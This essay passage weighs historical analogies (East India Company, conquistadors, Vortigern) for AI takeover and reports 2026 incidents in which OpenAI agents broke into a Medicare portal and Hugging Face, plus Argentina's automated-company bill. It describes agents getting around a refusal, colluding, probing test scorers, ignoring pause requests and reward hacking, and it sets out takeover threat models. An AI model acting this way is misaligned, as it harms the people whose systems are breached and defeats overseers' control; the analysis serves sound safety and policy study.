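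LeCun's critics could have made more use of the Company here. Parliament already knew a good deal about the misrule in Bengal when it rescued the Company in 1773, so a lack of warning was not its main problem. Even if LeCun is right that dangerous AI will show warning signs early, his argument also depends on the people in charge being willing to give up the profits.

He does trust them to some extent. In an Axios interview that The Mary Sue quotes, he said that rules and laws stop companies from making the economy go haywire, and that "It will be the same thing for AI." Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, is less relaxed about much the same history. He sees the history of profit-seeking companies and new technologies as a reason for new policy, because those companies have caused massive harm as well as great benefits.

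### Patel's divided rulers

Patel's worry starts with rival powers that have no legislature above them and so are already beyond the reach of law. CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment* transcribes another version of his comparison with the Company, from *Econ 102*, the economics writer Noah Smith's podcast. Patel also mentioned there the few hundred conquistadors who took over an empire of ten million people.

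He left several premises unstated. A complete version would be:

1. Human powers compete, and each would rather have capable AI systems on its side than face a rival that has them.
2. AI systems can deal with each power separately and help one against another.
3. The systems on different sides cooperate with each other better than the humans do, or a single system deals with every side.
4. The systems want control, or want something that control would help them get.
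5. They can therefore end up ruling all of these powers, even if the powers could have stopped them by acting together.

The first two premises fit Indian history well. In 1790 the Company allied with the Marathas and the Nizam of Hyderabad against Tipu Sultan, the ruler of Mysore, who lost half his territory two years later. In 1798 the Nizam accepted a subsidiary alliance and the Company troops that came with it, and in 1799 he helped the Company finally defeat Tipu. In 1803 the Company went to war with the leading Maratha chiefs, who by then had no strong neighbour left to join them.

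These rulers may have been acting sensibly. Suppose two neighbours each get 3 if neither hires the Company. If only one hires it, he gets 4 and his neighbour gets 0. If both hire it, they get 1 each. Each ruler does better by hiring the Company whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why even rulers who had foreseen this outcome would have had to trust each other to avoid it.

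The Company's defeats also support Patel's emphasis on division. When it attacked the Mughal Empire in 1686, Aurangzeb still held most of India together, and the Company lost. By the time of Plassey, the empire had split into rival states. But European armies had also become better drilled and armed in those seventy years.

Patel considers the Company from Bengal's point of view. His scenario has no principal whose orders the AI systems break, or at least does not depend on one. If a developer had perfect control over its systems and used them to play other countries off against each other, the danger would come from the developer, and Patel's argument would be about firms. His version therefore needs AI systems with aims of their own.

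The analogy also requires the AI systems to be fairly united, which is its least supported premise. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, asked Yudkowsky why many AI systems could not keep each other in check, so that people could go on enforcing the law. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligent systems could find ways to trust each other that humans lack, and would form a natural coalition without humans. D'Angelo replied that prosecutors and defence lawyers also have more in common with each other than with the people they represent, yet the legal system mostly works.

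If AI systems turned out to be rivals, people could play them off against each other, as the Company did with the Indian states. But Patel's argument does not require perfect unity among AI systems. The council at Madras quarrelled with Clive over his troops and with the Calcutta councillors over who was in charge, but they were united enough to defeat the Nawab because none of them wanted him to win.

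### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, developed the conquistador comparison in more detail in 2020. He was answering people who thought an AI system would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. His counterexamples were Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

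Each of them began with a tiny fraction of his opponents' resources and knew little about the place he was invading. Kokotajlo thought the invaders' technology was better but not overwhelmingly so. He guessed that diplomatic and strategic skill explained the rest, and that they had gained it from earlier Spanish and Portuguese conquests, while the local rulers had no chance to acquire it. An AI system might therefore succeed with a modest lead in technology and persuasion. It might even do so as an adviser, if the humans who took its advice defeated those who did not and came to depend on it.

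The conquerors also fought among themselves. Cortés defied his superior, the governor of Cuba, by invading Mexico, and had to defeat the force that came to arrest him. He is a much clearer example than Clive of a delegate who ignored a prohibition. Pizarro's side fell into civil war during the conquest of Peru. Kokotajlo inferred that AI systems could take over even while competing fiercely with each other, so a takeover would not require the natural coalition Yudkowsky expects.

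Kokotajlo's critics said he had underrated disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, the year before it fell, and an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, setting off a war over the succession. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Albuquerque in Asia, and that even if it had cut the strength of the American empires by 90 per cent, the Spaniards would still have been hugely outnumbered. One critic doubted this arithmetic, because a state that loses nine people in ten may also lose its chain of command and stop functioning. Kokotajlo at first added the qualification that such conquests happen in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories of the subject.

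Other critics disputed Kokotajlo's claim that the Europeans had only a modest lead in technology. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel weapons, and their infantry had never faced a cavalry charge. In the Indian Ocean, Portuguese ships had advantages that don't show up when comparing armies on land. If these critics are right, an AI system would need a bigger lead than Kokotajlo supposed.

Quoting only the number of conquerors, as Patel does, is also misleading. Cortés landed with about 500 soldiers but besieged the Aztec capital with tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, mostly from states that hated Aztec rule. This weakens the idea that a few hundred people can defeat an empire, but it supports Patel's argument about division.

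Kokotajlo's cases show that a small group can take over a much larger society without first becoming stronger than it, but they don't show how often this happens. He chose three successes. A list of failures could include the Company's war of 1686, or Japan, which Western fleets forced to open its ports in the 1850s but which modernised and kept its independence. The conquistadors' motives are no better evidence about AI systems than those of the Company's servants, because both groups wanted riches.

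### Intelligence and power

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues against the inference that superior intelligence wins, though he and Kokotajlo are both often read as making it. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. Someone pointed out that by this definition Donald Trump might be the most intelligent person in the world, and Patel adds that Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, physicists do not run the world, and the most powerful people are not the most intelligent.

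It is therefore a mistake to argue that because AI will be highly intelligent in the sense of being good at science and coding, it will also be highly intelligent in the sense of getting its way. Patel thinks power depends mostly on authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. Patel accepts that an AI system could have the skills and drives of a politician, but doubts that training it to write software is a good way to produce them.

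LeCun had made a similar point about motives in the 2019 debate, when he asked why orangutans, which are intelligent but live mostly alone, do not try to dominate each other. He thinks the urge to dominate comes from the evolution of social species and that engineers would have to build it into a machine deliberately. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks ambition comes automatically with intelligence, but it does not answer Russell, whose robot presses the button without any urge to dominate.

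Comparisons between people may also understate what intelligence can do, because humans differ much less in intelligence from each other than from other apes. Orangutans may not want to dominate anyone, but their survival now depends on what people decide to do with orangutan habitat.

Patel's evidence about groups also weakens his conclusion. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a country's average IQ predicts its prosperity much better than a person's IQ predicts their income. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. A reader replied to Patel that an AI system would resemble the country more than the inventor, since thousands of copies could work together and combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill. It is uncertain whether copies would act as a group,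 but if they did, Patel would be wrong to compare AI systems with individual physicists.

The essay weakens his Company analogy less than one might expect. Clive had money and disciplined troops, and important people in Bengal chose to work with him, so he need not have been cleverer than its bankers and generals. This is power from cooperation, much as Patel describes it. Scores on reasoning tests are therefore a poor guide to the danger from AI. It would be more useful to watch how much authority people hand over to AI systems and how easily they can take it back.

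Patel now expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, which he thinks is more likely than a single AI outwitting humanity. This scenario resembles the Company's trading more than its wars. It also requires less unity among the AI systems, since competing firms can displace human workers and managers without a common plan.

### Vortigern's Saxons

At Davos in 2026, Harari told a story in which the victim hires the people who replace him. In the fifth century, after the Roman army had left Britain, a king called Vortigern hired Saxons from across the North Sea to fight his enemies in the north. The Saxons did the fighting, then brought over more of their own people and took the land. The World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) includes the full audio of the session.

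To work as an argument about AI, the analogy needs several steps. A ruler hires outsiders because they can do something important better than his own people can. He comes to depend on them, and they learn how weak he is without them. They have their own aims, so they eventually take what he was paying them to protect. A government that uses AI systems to fight its wars because they fight better than its soldiers would then run the same risk.

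Like London, Vortigern is a principal who gives others a task. But when the Saxons turn on him, he has no distant Parliament or navy to fall back on, and he loses his own country, as Bengal's rulers did. The closest parallel in the Company's history is Oudh, whose rulers paid for the Company's brigade and gave up territory when they could not keep up the payments. Oudh is also better evidence than Vortigern's story, because treaties and accounts survive for it.

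Vortigern may never have existed in the form Harari describes. The earliest account is by Gildas, a British monk who probably wrote in the sixth century. He was preaching against the sins of his countrymen, and blamed the disaster on a "proud tyrant" and his advisers. Bede, who wrote in 731, gave the king's name as Vortigern and called the Saxon leaders Hengist and Horsa. A ninth-century Welsh history added that Vortigern handed over Kent to marry Hengist's daughter. Ancient DNA confirms that many people crossed the North Sea, but it cannot show whether a king invited the first of them.

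In Gildas's version, the quarrel begins when the Saxons complain that their monthly rations are too small and threaten to break the treaty unless they get more. Soldiers who need food and want land have an obvious reason to turn on a weak employer. An AI system needs electricity and computers, but that does not mean it wants more of them, and the legend is not evidence that it does.

Harari had said more about AI systems' aims in his 2023 debate with LeCun. LeCun compared AI to a knife, which people can use to cook or to kill. Harari answered that a knife cannot decide which to do, whereas AI is the first tool that can replace people in making decisions. He gave the example of social media, where managers set an algorithm to increase traffic and it found that hatred and conspiracy theories kept people on the platform. Harari thought that changing the algorithm afterwards would not easily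 reverse the political effects. LeCun answered that Harari was describing the Facebook of about 2015, and that the company had since changed its ranking system completely.

Facebook's algorithm is a good example of the danger of a badly chosen objective, but it is an odd match for the Saxons. It did what its managers had told it to do, in a way they had not foreseen, and it did not resist when Facebook changed the objective. The Saxons had their own plan and were loyal enough to each other to carry it out. Harari's comparison with Vortigern's mercenaries would hold only if AI systems pursued lasting aims, protected those aims from correction, and acted together.

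LeCun also imagines people hiring AI, but as staff. He said in the same debate that as a manager and a professor he tries to work only with people smarter than himself, and that everybody could one day have intelligent machines working for them in this way. Clever employees rarely overthrow their employers, partly because they share many of the same norms and partly because courts and police back their contracts. The servants the Company sent to Bengal were also staff, and both Clive and Hastings started out as clerks.

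Most hired soldiers do not take over either. European kings employed Swiss and German regiments for centuries and seldom lost territory to them. Those kings usually had other troops and could hire replacements. A government that uses AI in its army could do the same by keeping enough trained people, and systems from enough independent suppliers, to manage without any one system. This would do little good if all the systems shared the same hidden aim, but it would make a misbehaving system easier to remove.

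## OpenAI's agents in 2026: systems that exceeded their instructions and a firm that answered for them

Harari's mercenaries and Patel's AI coalition both depend on AI systems having aims of their own. In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into computers belonging to the Australian government and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, but the agents seem to have been trying to complete tasks OpenAI had set them, and OpenAI had to apologise and explain.

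### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got around a refusal on the statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

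The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in America). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, up to 54 days later. The team found it while reviewing billions of old training and test runs, a search prompted by the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, at least 29 days after recording the breach, by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.

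The government was also slow. Its systems had not detected the breach, its staff first looked at the email about a day and a half after it arrived, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after it was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

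Albanese also said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The public evidence supports only the claim that the agent kept looking for figures after a website had refused to supply them, not that it was defiant. In the Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said its models had "attempted to look up answers". The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and some internal file names, which were of no obvious value to OpenAI or anyone else.

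On 6 October, 26 days after the email, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Kwon said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter, so they had looked for technical contacts rather than ministers. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his claim that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to warn the New South Wales government of another breach within 48 hours.

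### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data, and was told that other methods would fail. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of these agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and took private data and credentials.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

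The main evidence for the agents' aims is their written reasoning, the text a model produces as it works out what to do next. METR found that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored, whereas early reports, such as one by Fortune (2026) in July, said they were looking for answers to the test. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly. An AI system classified the agents and METR had little time to check the results, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

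Many of the agents had a task that could not be solved in the required way. They had already found the data they needed by cheating, but wrongly thought the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to his data, but another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). Admiral Watson made a similarly odd distinction in 1757, when he supported the plot against the Nawab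 but would not sign the false treaty.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July, after an alert about its own network, and found the connection to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

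The table counts days from each breach, and uses Australian dates for Medicare.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 19 June | 11 July |
| OpenAI learns of it | By 12 August (54 days) | 20 July (9 days) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 10 September (83 days) | By 21 July (10 days) |
| The public learns of it | 24 September (97 days) | 16 July (5 days), but not OpenAI's role until 21 July (10 days) |

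These delays are much shorter than the almost eight months it took for news of Plassey to appear in The Gazette. But agents work much faster than armies. Hundreds of them joined the Hugging Face attack within hours, and the attack ended before OpenAI learned of it.

OpenAI quarantined the research model and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. Under new rules, staff must also pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

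### Fortunes, trials and allies

A Company servant who exceeded his orders in Bengal usually hoped to go home rich. The closest equivalent for these agents was a passing score, but some gave up their chance of one by volunteering for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, because other agents might learn something from the results.

The agents' training may explain their behavior in July better than any reward they could have expected then. OpenAI found that an agent assigned to recreate a piece of software had copied the original instead and received a high reward. This kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training then reinforced it. The East India Company's directors made a similar mistake when they kept the proceeds of wars they had not ordered and promoted the men who had fought those wars.

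Ordinary deterrence probably would not have worked on the agents. In the earlier model, a self-interested delegate holds back if its expected loss from being caught (*pL*) exceeds its gain from straying (*g*). An agent whose run is about to end has almost nothing to lose (*L* is close to zero), so even perfect monitoring would not deter it. METR found that, for the riskiest experiments, some agents deliberately recruited others that had little time left. Monitoring can still help, but only if someone uses it to stop the agents or to change how later models are trained.

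Parliament tried Warren Hastings for seven years, with his reputation and fortune at stake. Nobody can try an AI agent this way. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off access even for its own researchers, which is more like a product recall than a punishment. A court could instead question the people who trained the model, chose the test and decided which safeguards to use.

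Clive needed allies in Bengal who had their own reasons for helping him, whereas the agents found allies among other copies of the same models. METR looked at 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

This gives some support to the weakest premise of Patel's argument, that AI systems would cooperate better than humans do. But nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, they were taking the same test, and OpenAI trains some of its agents to work together. They also overwrote each other's work and ignored each other's requests to pause. A coalition between systems that rival companies had built for rival governments would be a much harder test of the premise.

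The agents also depended completely on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including every important leader of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Neither incident left an AI system with money, territory or people who relied on it. Some agents also gained wide access to OpenAI's own network, but lost it within days.

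OpenAI therefore had the opposite problem from Parliament in 1772, when removing the Company would have caused too much disruption. OpenAI could shut its agents down with fairly little disruption, because no customer relied on the research model, but it did not know in time what they were doing. Better monitoring would help OpenAI much more than it would have helped Parliament.

### The system's fault or the firm's

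The incidents support the system reading because no human wanted either breach. On 21 July Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote that he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as amazed that "all of this happened autonomously". The instructions in ExploitGym were also clear, unlike those in Kolt's example, where a user asks an agent to make $1 million without saying how and leaves it to guess what is allowed. OpenAI's agents often recognised that they had exceeded what was allowed and carried on.

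The case for negligence starts with what OpenAI did before July. It told the agents to hack something, gave many of them tasks they could not complete, and left out safeguards it uses in its public products. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent was posting messages for others and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not know how serious this behavior was, and OpenAI restarted the tests within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI, which says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

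OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. OpenAI measured this afterwards and on its own systems. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough for a company that carries out billions of runs. If only one run in 100 million led to a break-in, a billion runs would still produce ten break-ins.

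The Medicare breach did far less damage, but in one respect it is better evidence for the system reading, because the agent was only supposed to do research. An agent that hacks during a hacking test is at least doing the kind of thing its task called for. But much less is known about the Medicare agent's reasoning, because METR investigated only the July attack. Kwon called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated".

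The two explanations are compatible. The models' behaviour explains why the agents tried to break in, and OpenAI's choices explain why they could do it on such a scale before anyone stopped them. Uber's engineers had also left a safeguard off before the 2018 crash by disabling the car's emergency brake, but the car, unlike the agents, was not trying to get around its safeguards.

Negligence would not make OpenAI resemble the East India Company either, since a careless chemical firm can poison a river without governing anybody. OpenAI's control over information better supports applying the analogy to the company. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew that an Australian government website had been breached and the government did not. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman during this time, about a week before the email arrived. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by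 then.

A similar problem arose when OpenAI's agents attacked a wiki. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI confirmed the attack only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, though OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. The company called the attack misalignment and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. That may be true, but OpenAI could still have told the people affected.

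OpenAI also decided how far outsiders could investigate the Hugging Face attack. It invited METR in, supplied over a thousand transcripts and twice asked the investigators back for more work, and METR praised OpenAI for this. But OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They did not assess how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were adequate, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. From 1773 the East India Company's directors had to show ministers their letters from India, but METR had no comparable right to see OpenAI's records.

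### Australia's response

The Australian government ordered a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November, but did not publish the findings behind them. One recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Some reports describe this duty as settled. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, it is expected to be part of a law that the government plans to introduce in 2027, and disclosure has so far been voluntary. Kwon told the inquiry in October that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

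HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the Medicare agent broke no current law. The police statement it cites does not establish this, because the police said only that they had opened no investigation, as nobody had formally reported a crime. According to the article, OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty. A new regulator would be able to test models independently and fine companies, and companies that reported incidents promptly could expect some protection. This protection would address the delay in the Medicare case by making it safer for a company to report a breach promptly than to wait.

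The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was loaded. A court could presumably convict a company without deciding whether the model was misaligned or the test badly designed, since in either case the company should have taken precautions. But prosecutors would still have to know which company to charge, and for about a week Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it.

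## Argentina's proposal for non-human corporations: the system as the company

In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a kind of company that might have no people in it, and he took the Dutch East India Company as his model. An AI system would run the firm, so the analogy would apply to both the company and the system.

Milei set out the idea in a *Financial Times* article titled "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself", to which Federico Sturzenegger, his minister of deregulation, contributed. RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* dates the article to 3 June, and PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* dates it to 4 June. In the article, Milei promised to leave AI unregulated, keep taxes competitive and create a legal category of "non-human corporations", which AI agents or robots would operate. The Nerve (2026) quotes a passage from it stating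 that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required".

Milei compared the proposal with the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. He credits the company with inventing limited liability, the rule that investors can lose only what they put in, and thinks this made Amsterdam a centre of world trade. In his view, companies whose AI systems use their own judgement in unpredictable surroundings could not exist without the same protection.

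### What the bill would allow

An early report, Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*, correctly said that the bill Argentina had filed, a scheme for large investments called the Super RIGI, did not include the proposal for non-human corporations. But a different bill, which would replace the entire 1972 company law, reached the Senate at about the time the article appeared.

Article 14 of that bill creates the "automated company", which MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* describes as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. Its name must include the word "Automatizada". iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original text also let AI agents fill the board of directors.

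The bill is more cautious than the article. Sturzenegger told senators in June that an automated company would be a subtype of the ordinary share company, with all its duties. Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the companies registry, said the bill covers only companies that identify their partners or ultimate beneficiaries, according to El Cronista's *Sociedades con IA*. So the bill would allow companies without staff and possibly without directors, but unlike the article, it would not allow companies without owners.

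Senators were uneasy even about the milder version. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, said somebody would have to take responsibility for an automated company. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* quotes her as wanting at least one "legal person" on the board competent to control automated systems. A legal person can be another company, so under that wording a second firm with little money might have taken responsibility for the first. Later that month, El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* reported that the new text would require identifiable humans and that Sturzenegger had agreed.

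The bill was still in the Senate in early October. The companies registry had brought in some of the bill's other provisions, such as simpler registration, by resolution in September, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026). Milei has called Congress back for December to consider 11 subjects, and company law is not among those listed in El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026). Congress can consider only the subjects on his list in these sessions, so it will not vote on automated companies before 2027 unless he changes the list.

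### Amsterdam and Batavia

At Davos, where he told the story of Vortigern's mercenaries, Harari had also warned that governments might one day make AI models legal persons. He replied to Milei in the *Financial Times* on 8 June, and La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* quotes him at length.

He agrees that AI-run companies could create enormous wealth, but he objects that legal personhood would bring many other powers with it. A company that can own property and hire people can also sue its critics and give money to politicians, and an AI system that runs the company could do all of this with no human involved. Argentina has let companies donate to election campaigns since 2019, within limits, so these donations would require no further change in the law.

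Harari also expects AI-run companies to be very good at finding loopholes. *AI Legal Personhood*, Ratopati's translation of his article, cites as evidence an experiment by the nonprofit Palisade Research, in which some AI models that were losing at chess to a strong program cheated by tampering with the game. Harari asks what such models would do if the game were business and the board were a country. A chess experiment is weak evidence for a forecast about economies, but the Hugging Face attack a month later was a more serious case of the same behaviour.

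Harari ends with the Dutch East India Company's conduct in Asia. The company burned Jayakarta in 1619 and built a new city, Batavia, on the site, from which it governed an empire for the benefit of its shareholders. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) adds that the company slaughtered people in the Banda Islands who resisted its demand that they trade only with it. Harari warns that Argentina could become an "AI state", whose people would find it even harder to rebel against non-human corporations than Indonesians did against the Dutch.

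Milei and Harari therefore use the same company for opposite purposes. Milei is interested in the legal form that benefited its investors in Amsterdam, while Harari is concerned with how people in Java and Banda suffered from its conduct.

Milei's account of the legal form is oversimplified. The English Company had been a legal person since 1600. The historians Oscar Gelderblom, Abe de Jong and Joost Jonker found in *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (2013) that limited liability for the Dutch company's managers came from two decades of improvisation, as the company struggled to pay for its Asian trade, rather than from its original design. When the company collapsed at the end of the eighteenth century, limited liability protected its investors, but the Dutch state took over its territories and its debts of more than 100 million guilders, which taxpayers had to cover.

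In a communiqué on 18 June, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026), Milei answered Harari's account of the Dutch East India Company's conduct. He points out that the Dutch state had delegated sovereign powers to the company, including military force and the right to make treaties, and concludes that "it was the State that caused and allowed the abuse". An Argentine AI company would have no such powers, and the law could dissolve it or seize its assets.

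This is a good objection to the comparison with Jayakarta, which the Dutch company took with soldiers its charter allowed. The English Company is a harder case for Milei. Its right to tax Bengal came from the Mughal emperor, whom it had just defeated, and it gained its hold over Oudh largely by selling protection and collecting the debt. Charles II had let it raise armies, so Milei could still blame the English state for the first step. But a supplier might gain a similar hold through contracts alone if its customer is too dependent to leave.

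His remedy also assumes that whoever is harmed can use the law against the company. Argentina could dissolve an automated company that cheated its customers in Paraguay, but Paraguay could only seize the company's assets there and ask Argentina to act.

### What personhood would give an AI system

Legal personhood is the legal capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Under the Argentine bill, the company would have this capacity, but the AI system would not. ChatGPT would not acquire a company's legal personhood by running it, just as a hired manager does not. The table compares this arrangement with today's usual one and with a more radical proposal to make AI systems themselves legal persons.

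| | Ordinary company that uses AI | Automated company, bill as filed | AI system as a legal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the property and is party to the contracts? | The company | The company | The AI system |
| Who makes the decisions? | Human directors | AI agents, possibly including the whole board | The AI system |
| Who pays for harm? | The company, and sometimes its directors | The company, up to its assets | The AI system, up to its assets |
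| Who can end it? | Shareholders, creditors or a court | Shareholders, creditors or a court | A court could seize its assets, but copies of the software might keep running |

In the middle column, the AI system is a delegate with considerable power but no money of its own. The company's shareholders can replace it with a different model, or sell the company and keep the proceeds. The East India Company's servants in Calcutta were formally in the same position, but they also traded on their own account and could take their profits home.

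Milei's article would change the last row. Without shareholders, nobody inside the company could vote to close it, so only creditors or the state could. Creditors would have no reason to act while the company was paying them. The state would need a legal ground for dissolving the company, and might never have one if the company stayed just within the law.

Ramírez told the senators in June that software will not commit a crime unless someone programs it to, according to Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026). He was talking about decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on fixed rules in a shared digital ledger and which the bill would also recognise. The claim is reasonable for that kind of software, apart from bugs, but unreliable for the AI agents in Article 14. OpenAI's agents showed this less than three weeks later, when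 they broke into Hugging Face although their instructions ruled out such methods.

### A loss larger than the company's assets

Under Article 14 as filed, an automated company is liable with its own assets for any damage its AI agents cause. Milei regards this as a protection. If an AI cheated him, he writes, he would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than nothing.

Suppose an investor puts $2 million into an automated company that stores medicines for hospitals. Its AI agent cuts the electricity bill by letting the cold rooms run close to the highest permitted temperature. One night the rooms get too warm, and $10 million worth of medicines spoil. The hospitals sue and win. The company has $2 million and no other debts, so the hospitals recover $2 million and bear the other $8 million themselves. The investor loses his $2 million and owes nothing more.

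The same rule affects decisions made before the accident. Suppose the cheaper setting saves $300,000 a year, which the company pays out to the investor, but carries a 5 per cent chance each year of spoiling the stock. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, which is more than the saving. But the investor can lose only $2 million, so his expected loss is $100,000 a year. He gains $200,000 a year on average, and an AI agent that served him perfectly would choose the cheaper setting.

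An ordinary limited company creates this temptation too, but Argentine law makes its directors personally liable, without limit, for damage they cause by managing badly. The hospitals could therefore also sue a human director who approved the setting. She might not have $8 million, but the risk of losing her house would give her a reason to check the thermometers. Sturzenegger's assurance that automated companies keep all the duties of share companies is much less reassuring if the board consists of AI agents, because the rule on directors' personal liability then applies to nobody.

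The company might also have far less than $2 million. Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the companies registry, told the Senate that the bill abolishes share capital, the sum that investors commit to a company, and that its main purpose is to free business owners from liability (reported in MDZ's *Empresas sin dueños humanos*). If the investor left only $50,000 in the company, the cheaper setting would cost him an expected $2,500 a year. Nissen served under governments opposed to Milei's politics, but this calculation supports his point about liability.

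Compulsory insurance would fix much of this. To cover the missing $8 million, an insurer would have to charge at least $400,000 a year, which is more than the cheaper setting saves. It would probably inspect the cold rooms itself. In Ámbito's *Sociedades dirigidas por la Inteligencia Artificial*, Hugo Delboy, a technical specialist, asked for liability insurance, active supervision and a means of disconnecting the agents. Insurance would work less well for rare disasters, because insurers have no record of past losses to base a price on.

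The example does not require a misaligned AI. The investor gains from the risk while the hospitals bear it, so the bill as filed is at least as dangerous under the firm reading as under the system reading. Brakel (2026) makes the same point about large firms in *Should AIs be people too?*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for human control of AI. A large firm could set up an AI entity to take risks the firm would not take in its own name, and let the entity fail if things went wrong.

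### Prison and bankruptcy

Harari thinks AI chief executives would also be hard to deter. Human executives care about the company, but they care even more about staying out of prison, and the threat of prison wouldn't deter an AI system. An AI executive might identify completely with its company, and Harari expects it would do anything to keep the company from going bankrupt.

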